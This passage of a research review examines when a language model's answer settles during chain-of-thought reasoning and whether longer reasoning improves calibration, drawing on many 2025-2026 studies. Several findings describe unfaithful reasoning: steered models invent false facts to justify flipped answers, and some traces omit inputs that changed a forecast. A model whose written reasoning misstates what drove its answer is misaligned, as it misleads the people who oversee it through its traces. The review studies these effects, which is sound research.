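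The effect also seems to depend on whether reasoning can uncover something new. Reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%, but its accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions fell from 71.1% to 69.0%. On a set of questions that require several facts, reasoning raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the model had to recall the facts and by 7.4 when the prompt supplied them. A question like whether 391 is prime resembles the algebra problems, because dividing by 17 gives the same result whatever the model believed beforehand.

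### Models trained to reason

We can learn little from either study about models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which training rewards them for good final answers. Wan and colleagues tested none, and He and colleagues tested only one, DeepSeek R1, leaving a systematic study for later. R1 showed the least entrenchment of their models. On ChangeMyView its average slope was 0.051, compared with 0.112 for the other five models, and its credences were more likely than those of the other models to move towards the truth.

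Later work partly supports the idea that this training helps. *DERELAB* (2026) tested conclusions that a new fact can overturn, as when we infer that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of inference. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the facts that weakened a conclusion, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

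*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used pairs of invented findings that differed only in the direction of the effect. A consistent model's response to both findings together should equal its two separate responses combined. Qwen3 without thinking missed this by 7.54 decibels, or a factor of more than five in the odds. GPT-5.6 Sol missed it by 0.26 decibels and Claude Opus 5 by 0.55, which are factors of about 1.06 and 1.14. The same model was more consistent when it answered with a reasoning trace than without one. The test measures consistency rather than entrenchment, but a model that strongly favoured one side would be unlikely to pass.

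First answers can still be stubborn. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, had models answer immediately and then answer again with full reasoning. This is how often the reasoning ended in the same wrong answer, among questions that the model got wrong at first:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 26% | 32% |
| DetectBench (clues in a text) | 36% | 35% |
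| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 62% | 59% |

The larger model did no better overall. On academic questions, though, roughly seven in ten wrong first answers changed, so the reasoning often did more than confirm the first answer. Repeating an answer doesn't prove bias either, because a question may mislead the model the same way each time.

Shen and Yao also found that Qwen3-8B tended to favour its latest answer. When the model had given one confident answer partway through a trace and a different one at the end, they asked it to choose between the two without telling it which came later. It picked the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in 6.7% of cases on academic questions and in none on the stories.

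### When new evidence arrives

Akke and colleagues developed their correction for models that receive data as they work. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds, seeing the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge read each trace and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient was to be in the best recipe.

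Even after the correction, the slopes were negative in every round. The models overreacted to new results instead of staying too close to their initial views. Credences moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. Giving the models less prior knowledge to rely on, by removing the chemical names, didn't change the pattern. Credences inferred from the models' choices gave the same result as those from their reasoning.

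This is consistent with the result from He and colleagues, whose models received no new information while they reasoned. A model could grow too confident in its view without new data and still drop that view too readily when data arrives. Entrenchment is the more relevant danger for the settled-point proposal, which concerns reasoning without new information. But if both results hold, a single observation may overturn a credence that looks fixed at the end of a trace.

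A model is also less likely to change an earlier answer that it can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered a question, received advice, and then answered again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when their first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. A model can see everything it has written in a reasoning trace, which alone may make it less likely to revise its early conclusions. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a trace affects the conclusion more than any other step.

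Debate gives each side another reason to hold its position. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models assigned to opposing sides estimated their chance of winning throughout the debate. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although only one side can win. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, they still ended at 57.1%. These are the debaters' own estimates, whereas GPT-4o, judging from outside, recorded no significant drift in the forecasting debates.

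The drift may start before the model has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on models' activations to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. In some cases the probes could predict the decision before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations along the direction that encoded the decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. After a flip, the model often gave reasons for the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

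## When the answer settles inside a reasoning trace

A model may have made some decisions before it writes any reasoning, but it reaches other answers only by working them out in writing. Early experiments tested five small Qwen1.5 models, which had no special training in reasoning, on short arithmetic problems with three answer options. One problem was 10 plus 50, times 100, divided by 50. The 4B model, which has about four billion parameters, got 42.0% of the questions right without written reasoning and 88.2% with it.

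The experiments measured these traces in three ways, which gave different results. Forced answers were barely more accurate 60% to 80% of the way through a trace than at its beginning, and improved only at the very end. Linear probes, the simplest kind of activation probe, did little better than chance until the model had calculated the number in the trace. But the models were much more consistent when they finished partial traces afresh, ten times from each cut. For every model except the smallest, nearly all the new endings were right on questions that the original trace got right, wherever the trace was cut.

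The 391 example has the same split, with resampling pointing to "not prime" while the forced answer is still "prime".

### Four ways to read a partial trace

| Method | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | what the model would say if it had to reply now | one short extra reply per cut |
| Activation probe | whether the activations contain enough to predict the final answer | access to the activations, and finished traces for training |
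| Resampling | where the reasoning is likely to end from here | many full continuations per cut |
| Second model as reader | whether the text so far gives the coming answer away | only the text |

Forcing an answer interferes with what it is meant to measure. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) point out that the added text pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating, and that the exact wording can matter too. The model may also copy an answer already in the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models build up to an answer step by step as they write, but when they read a finished trace, they go by any answer it states outright. So once a trace contains "the answer is B", later forced answers may stay at B for that reason alone. Even without these problems, a forced answer shows only when an answer becomes available.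 *Drop the Act* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the written steps support the answer and whether they caused it.

Whether a probe detects an answer partway through a reasoning trace can depend on the probe's design. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes linear probes on Gemma-3 27B that read the activations at one token at a time. Their accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of probe on the same model, DeepSeek-R1. A single-token probe predicted R1's final answer 32% of the time, where chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to use, predicted it 88% of the time. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no answer yet, and the Gemma result may not mean that the model forms its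 answer only at the end.

A probe can also mislead when it predicts accurately. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from the first few tokens of a trace whether the trace will end correctly. Given one successful and one failed trace from anywhere in the data, the probe ranked them correctly 85% of the time after four tokens. When both traces came from the same problem, it ranked them correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The probe had learned to recognise hard problems rather than failing attempts. Probes that predict the answer itself could similarly pick up something in the question that makes one answer likely.

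Resampling is the most direct way to find out where a trace is heading, but it is noisy and takes a lot of compute. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues draw 16 continuations from each cut. With that many, a true chance of 0.50 will look like 0.31 or less, or 0.69 or more, about one time in five. The results also depend on how long each continuation is allowed to be. When Bulut allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the success rate jumped partway through a trace, which looked like a breakthrough. With 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from almost the beginning. The jumps had marked the point where the remaining work began to fit within the token limit. Bulut then compared continuing a trace with starting again, for 178 pairings of a problem and a small model. In 84 pairings, the model never reliably solved the problem. Among the rest, only one jump showed progress that a fresh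 start couldn't match.

If we look only at reasoning traces that end correctly, the chance of a correct ending can rise along the way even when the model gathers no evidence. Bachmann and colleagues prove that in such traces this chance rises on average with each token, and they interpret the rise as evidence building up, but selection alone would produce it. Suppose a model writes a page of irrelevant text and then picks one of two answers at random. Its chance of being right is 0.50 until it picks, and 1 or 0 afterwards. If we keep only the traces that end correctly, each one goes from 0.50 to 1. The same selection effect applies to any graph of a model's confidence in the answer it ended up giving.

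A second model that reads the trace can't detect influences that the trace leaves out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompt. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would have between two runs of the same prompt, so a reader couldn't have told from it that the article mattered.

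### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues applied three of these methods, all except resampling, to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a common test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the trace so far and either predicted the model's final answer or replied that it couldn't tell. A reading counted as accurate if it matched the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was right.

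On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast the two accuracies rose. Suppose the reader's accuracy rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.90 over a trace while the probe's rises from 0.85 to 0.95. The increases are 0.70 and 0.10, so the gap score is 0.60. A score near zero means that accuracy from the written reasoning and accuracy from the internal signal rose at about the same rate.

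| Gap score | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against reader | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against reader | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe against reader | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answer against reader | 0.334 | 0.185 |

Because the score compares rates, it would also be zero if the probe stayed 0.20 ahead of the reader throughout. Some of the reader's delay on MMLU-Redux arose because it was instructed to hold back unless the text clearly leaned towards an answer. But it had the same instructions on GPQA-Diamond, so they can't explain why R1's score fell almost to zero there. GPT-OSS's score on GPQA-Diamond, the harder test, was still more than half its score on MMLU-Redux, so even there it often had an answer before its reasoning revealed one.

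Two of R1's traces show the extremes. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. From the first step on, the probe put more than 90% on the final answer. The other question was about printing part of a list in the programming language Python 3. The probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and R1's reasoning about each option raised its probability to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

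Like the plateau in the 391 example, that 90% would have misled anyone who took it for a settled answer.

Changes of course in the text do seem to be related to changes in the model's belief. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. In these traces, about 2.0% of steps backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation, compared with 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. These ratios of about two to one are much weaker than the abstract's description of such steps as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. The timing of the steps relative to the shifts was also inconsistent. R1 tended to reconsider in the steps after a shift on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS seemed to change course before the shifts.

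If the answer is ready early, stopping early should reduce accuracy only slightly. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. At two confidence thresholds, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy while using 68% and 50% fewer tokens.

Which questions are easy depends on the model. The same researchers tested smaller models distilled from R1, which means they were trained to imitate its written output. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. The smallest model may have to work out answers that the full R1 can recall from memory. In two larger distilled models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe did not. Boppana and colleagues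 suggest that a model interrupted mid-calculation may give an answer that fits only the calculation so far.

### A jump or a climb?

Averaging over many traces can make sudden changes look gradual, because the changes happen at different points in different traces. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the change in each trace separately. On 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic, they forced an answer after every reasoning step and measured the entropy of the model's predictions as it wrote that answer. In three small reasoning models, the entropy stayed high and then fell abruptly. Forced answers were right less than 20% of the time before the fall and more than 60% after it.

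The graph that shows this most clearly needs careful reading, because Xu and colleagues lined up the traces at their sharpest fall in entropy before averaging them. Randomly fluctuating lines averaged this way would also show a sharp drop at that point. But individual traces in their paper show the same pattern, and Scalena and colleagues found it without lining anything up. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b on competition-style mathematics, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

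A model's answer can change abruptly without having been hidden in the model beforehand. In the 391 example, the credence in "prime" collapses in one step because that step contains the factorization. Scalena and colleagues tested how much the earlier text mattered by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. When they cut the trace at the jump and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in only 61% of cases. When they kept the full trace and changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95%. The comparison is a little uneven because the second test left the working before the jump intact. Still, the model was clearly using the numbers it had written before it reached its answer.

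The point where the answer settles varies a lot. Xu and colleagues found it 30% to 34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. Scalena and colleagues report that the model matters more than the difficulty. Gemma 4's answer usually settled in the first quarter of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b's around the middle or later. Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of traces, because Scalena and colleagues left out every trace where the model was right without reasoning, which removed the easiest cases.

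Before the jump, models often hold other answers with some confidence. Scalena and colleagues found such provisional answers in many of gpt-oss-20b's traces, with an average probability of 0.69. The model tended to consider the same ones when it tried a problem again, so they aren't just random noise. But repeating an answer doesn't make it the model's final view.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

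Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at least once on only 32% of questions, averaged over all their tasks. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the forced answer stayed the same from start to finish. After its last change of answer, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

A model can seriously weigh an alternative and return to its first answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning did nothing. How often the answer changes also depends on how the model learned to reason. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested models mainly on questions where written reasoning is known to help little, such as those about everyday knowledge. Models distilled from R1 changed their first answer in 65% of cases, while ordinary chat models and models trained directly by reinforcement learning did so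 in about a quarter. The distilled models often became confident in their answer only in the last few steps.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso went further and tried to change models' answers before the models had written any reasoning. Their paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026), covers five small chat models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They took the activations at the last token before the reasoning and found the direction that separated cases ending in "yes" from cases ending in "no". Given one case of each kind, they could usually use this direction to tell which was which more than 90% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 69% to 88%, on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

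They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model reasoned. In many settings this flipped more than half of the originally correct answers, and pushing in an unrelated direction flipped fewer. In the reasoning that followed, the model sometimes invented a false fact to support the new answer, and sometimes stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

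If a state predicts a model's answer, and altering the state changes that answer, it looks a lot like a belief. But Cox and colleagues doubt that the models contain anything as specific as "my answer is no". The direction may represent a general concept such as "implausible", which settles the answer once the model applies it to the sentence. In one model trained to reason, they could partly read the answers in advance but had little success changing them. The method may have been too weak for that model, or the model's early leaning may have had less influence on its final answer.

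Forecasting is a useful case because it calls for degrees of confidence. Sarfati and colleagues compared Eternis-Forecaster 32B with and without its reasoning. The model stated almost the same confidence either way. The answer it gave when forced to respond without reasoning matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. That may be close to the maximum possible, since a smaller model in the same family gave its own most common answer in at most 66% of runs. Reasoning mainly shifted probability towards the candidate already leading, and it raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

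These questions are certainly hard, yet the model's first and settled answers were mostly the same, so difficulty doesn't quite separate the cases. The difference depends on whether reasoning can produce something new, as the results of Wan and colleagues also suggested. Thinking longer about an election, for example, gives the model no new information about the votes.

### What the model believed all along

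When R1 reasons about the New World Order, the settled-point proposal yields the same answer as asking R1 at the start. Saying that R1 "believed this all along" has a clear meaning here, because the same answer could be read at every step. But for such questions, the proposal adds little to the Minimal Assent Connection and takes more work to apply.

When a model reaches an answer by reasoning, it is hard to say that it believed that answer from the beginning. Two runs on the same prompt have the same weights, and so the same activations before the first word of reasoning. In the 391 example, nine runs in ten end at "not prime" and the tenth ends at "prime". If each run uncovered what the model believed at the start, the model would have believed both answers at the start.

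Real traces split like this. Bulut took 148 partial traces whose first four continuations had mixed results and increased the number of continuations to eight. For 55 of these traces, three to five of the eight continuations succeeded. The model was about as likely to end up right as wrong from the same text, so neither answer can be identified as the view it already had at that point.

A defender of the proposal could answer that the model's original belief is whatever it would conclude in most runs. That is a fact about the model, but it is closer to an ability than a belief. Philosophers distinguish a belief that someone holds without thinking about it from a readiness to form one. Most people believe that 17 is less than 391 even if they have never thought about it, and would bet on it at once. Anyone who can multiply is ready to believe that 17 × 23 = 391, but until they do the multiplication,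 they would bet as though they didn't know.

The small Qwen1.5 models were in the second position. On sums that the original trace got right, the 4B model almost always reached the right answer when it could write out the steps. Without them, it more often picked a wrong one. The obvious explanation for its first reply is that it hadn't done the sum, and that reply would be inexplicable if the model had believed the right answer all along.

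There may be intermediate cases, where reasoning works as a memory aid. A model might write down several facts about a treaty and then produce a date that was stored in its weights but that it couldn't retrieve at first. The reasoning does uncover the date, but until then the date fails the test of explaining behaviour because it has no influence on the model's outputs or choices.

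## Whether longer reasoning makes confidence more accurate

A model's confidence can keep changing after its answer has settled. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500. They made it give an answer and a confidence level at each token. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct. The confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting detail, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. Under the fixed-answer version of the proposal, the belief settles at the start of this trace, while under the steady-credence version it settles later.

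Anyone who wants to use the settled credence in an honesty test or a decision needs to know whether reasoning makes it more accurate or merely higher. Studies disagree, partly because they measure different things.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. It ranks its answers well if it is more confident in the right ones than in the wrong ones. Reasoning can change its calibration without changing its ranking, as in these five invented cases:

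| Case | Answer | Confidence before reasoning | Confidence after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Average | 60% right | 0.65 | 0.90 |

No answer changes, so accuracy stays at 60%. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grows from 0.05 to 0.30, and the Brier score worsens from 0.19 to 0.31. But confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as before. The AUROC, the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence (counting ties as half), is 5/6, or about 0.83, both before and after reasoning. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

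Researchers usually calculate calibration error by sorting answers into bins by confidence, then averaging the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models. Each model answered questions from six question sets and then chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the published figures for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every test. This looks like a copying error, so there may be only 30 independent comparisons.

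Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B got 71.8% right with a calibration error of 0.129, and the distilled R1 model built on the same base got 72.7% right with an error of 0.042. Yoon and colleagues also made the models answer after each tenth of a reasoning trace. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the trace went on, while the ordinary models' did not improve and sometimes got worse.

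To find out which part of the trace mattered, they had GPT-4.1 edit the distilled model's traces and then asked for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| What the model saw | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| The trace without phrases like "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| The trace without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
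| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

A reasoning trace that only built up the case for the final answer left the model about as badly calibrated as no trace. Removing the hedging phrases made calibration worse but improved the ranking of answers by confidence.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how long a distilled R1 model reasoned about 270 questions on facts and mathematics, adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped too early. Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, AUROC improved even though accuracy didn't.

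This result concerns ranking, and the model remained overconfident. Its average confidence was about 95% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Since 63% of its answers were right, its average confidence overall was about 89%, which is 26 points higher than its accuracy.

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no stored confidence level to look up, so it has to write out alternative answers before it can estimate how uncertain it is. As evidence, they had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, score confidence from the reasoning trace alone. After 3,400 tokens, its scores ranked the answers almost as well as the first model's own confidence did (0.841 against 0.851). But the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on individual questions.

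Another of their results counts against the strong form of this explanation. The variation among ten short answers per question, sampled without any reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.88. The model's output probabilities therefore contained good information about its uncertainty before it reasoned, but the model couldn't express that information in its stated confidence.

### An early guess that later text reinforces

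Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that long reasoning can make a model overconfident. Their explanation, the commitment model, has three steps:

1. The language model makes an initial guess, which shapes the first few words of the trace.
2. It writes the rest one token at a time, based on the question, the guess and the text so far. Text that agrees with the guess is likelier than text that contradicts it, and becomes likelier still as agreeing text builds up.
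3. It gives an answer and a confidence. The larger the share of the trace that agrees with the guess, the higher the confidence.

Under Hiremath and Hiremath's assumptions, the final answer is right only if the guess was, so extra reasoning raises confidence without changing accuracy, as in the five invented cases. This result depends heavily on agreeing text becoming ever more likely. If every new token had the same 80% chance of agreeing with the guess, the share of agreeing tokens would stay around 80% however long the trace became, and confidence wouldn't rise. Hiremath and Hiremath didn't measure this share in real traces.

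A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 47 trick questions under prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. The average confidence in this table is the sum of the reported accuracy and gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.95 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.98 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
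| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.99 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 0.98 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last column can't be right, because calibration error averages the sizes of the gaps in all the bins and so can never be smaller than the overall gap. Hiremath and Hiremath rely on this column to conclude that calibration was worst after brief reasoning. The overall gap, however, was largest with no reasoning and about half as large with the most reasoning. Confidence started at 0.95 and had little room to rise, while accuracy rose by 28 points.

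Only 42% of the replies contained a usable answer and confidence. If hesitant replies were more likely to be unusable, the usable ones would make the model look more confident than it was.

The increase in accuracy also contradicts the commitment model, in which reasoning can never correct the initial guess. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models change their answers, especially when they reason at length. The distilled reasoning models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested did so in most cases. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that self-correction and hypothesis testing consistently increase when models are trained to think.

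In the 391 example, the commitment model fits the plateau, where each failed division supports the first guess of "prime", but it doesn't account for the step where 17 turns out to be a factor. Even on the plateau, rising confidence isn't necessarily a fault, because a number is more likely to be prime when more trial divisions have failed to find a factor.

The commitment model may still describe some traces well. Llama-3.1-8B was told that all A are B and all B are C, then asked whether all C are A. It wrongly answered "yes" with a confidence of 1.0, both without reasoning and after a few sentences of it. The edited traces in the study by Yoon and colleagues also roughly fit the commitment model, because they contained only text that supported the final answer, and they left the model overconfident. A reasonable interpretation is that one-sided reasoning inflates confidence, and that models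 trained to reason do so less one-sidedly.

### Confidence that comes from reading the trace

Token probability, the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, can rise during reasoning even when the answer is wrong. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tracked the probability that Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, gave to its eventual answer as it reasoned through a set of visual mathematics problems. This probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer turned out to be right or wrong.

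Some of this rise is a selection effect from tracking only a model's eventual answer. But because the rates were equal, the reasoning didn't widen the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

Welch and colleagues suspected that the model was partly reading the answer off its own trace. They tested this by masking every mention of the final answer in the traces for 3,900 questions about photographs, all of which had traces that mentioned it. Their ranking score is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

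| What the model saw | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Its full trace | 0.141 |
| The trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| The trace with as many random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored nearly all of the lost quality, but on the mathematics problems it raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. Mathematical reasoning can make the answer obvious without stating it, so masking the stated answer may not be enough.

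They also had the model reason about the same mathematics problem and answer it again, with all its earlier work still in view. After one round, the probability it gave the answer rose almost to certainty, though they report no matching gain in accuracy. By the steady-credence definition, its belief had settled, but probably because it was repeating what it had just written.

The forced-answer credence also comes from token probabilities, so these results add to the worry that late in a trace it may only reflect a conclusion the model has already written.

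### Questions the model keeps getting wrong

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested the stated confidence of four reasoning models and found that it was often above 85% even when the models were wrong. The team could vary the amount of reasoning in only two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both released in early 2025.

More reasoning had opposite effects on calibration in two of the tests. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and cut calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that the models mostly got wrong, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by more. Calibration improved on average across all five tests, although Mei and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

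That summary is based partly on the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

Longer reasoning can raise confidence in wrong answers even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.50, and 50 are right. After more reasoning, it corrects 40 of its mistakes and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. It is now right 90 times out of 100, so it is perfectly calibrated at both stages. Yet on the ten questions it still gets wrong, its confidence has risen by 40 points. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of a real problem, because it counts all the questions and accuracy hardly improved.

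### Why the studies disagree

The way researchers measure confidence explains a good deal. Welch and colleagues compared three measures using the same four models and four sets of questions, which gives 16 combinations:

| Measure of confidence | Combinations where reasoning improved calibration |
|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 3 of 16 |
| Model's judgment of whether its answer is right | 10 of 16 |
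| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 16 of 16 |

Measuring agreement between samples avoids the problem of a model reading its own conclusion, because each sample reasons separately. If a model reasons its way to a different answer on each run, it will be confident every time, but its answers won't agree.

Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence is also a different kind of signal from token probability. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models working without reasoning, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence on a labelled scale. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether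 the model would give its answer than whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain, the rest still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted correctness. Stated confidence also predicted choices better than correctness in four reasoning models.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the task. Welch and colleagues found that the model's own judgment became better calibrated in all eight combinations involving mathematics or expert-level questions, but in only two of the eight involving general knowledge or pet breeds. Mei and colleagues found a similar contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA. Reasoning seems to improve calibration most reliably when it can also improve the answer. Factual recall is a partial exception, since Yoon and colleagues found gains there, as did Podolak and Verma.

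Training may explain that exception. The models in those two studies had learned to consider alternatives, and the alternatives a model rejects can help it judge how confident to be. Giving an ordinary model three worked examples of such reasoning cut its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks got harder, models that reasoned at length became less confident, while models that reasoned briefly stayed just as confident.

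Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so longer traces are more likely to end in wrong answers even if the extra reasoning does no harm. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929, in models with and without reasoning training. The signal carried over poorly to other subjects. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), much of what researchers detect when they filter out low-confidence traces is this link between length and error.

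Most of the calibration benefit from making a given reasoning trace longer seems to come early. Yoon and colleagues found that forcing models to continue past their natural stop didn't reliably improve calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because their accuracy fell while their confidence stayed high. The proposal defines belief by what further reasoning would do, so it needs evidence about this later stretch of reasoning, where the evidence for improvement is weakest.

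### A settled credence that is too high

If a model's credence reliably settles at 0.90 on questions it gets right 60% of the time, the definition can still stand, because it allows overconfident beliefs just as it allows false ones. Kumaran's results give some support to calling such a number a belief, since stated confidence helps predict what the model does with its answer. In an honesty test, a model that reports 90% confidence on these questions would be sincere, but badly mistaken about how often it is right.

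In the invented cases, the average confidence before reasoning was within 0.05 of the accuracy, and reasoning only moved it further away. This removes a reason to prefer the settled credence to the first one. The settled credence can still be called the model's considered view, even though reasoning didn't improve it.

There may also be no single settled credence. For one answer, a model could end with a token probability of 0.99, a stated confidence of 0.80, and agreement with only 60% of its other runs, and all three numbers could be stable. Welch and colleagues' results suggest that agreement is the best calibrated of the three, which supports the averaged version of the proposal. But agreement describes many runs, and the stated confidence may better predict what the model does in this one.

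*CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether its particular answer is correct. These are different claims, so a difference between the two estimates isn't always a change of mind. The problem doesn't arise for a fixed claim such as "391 is prime".

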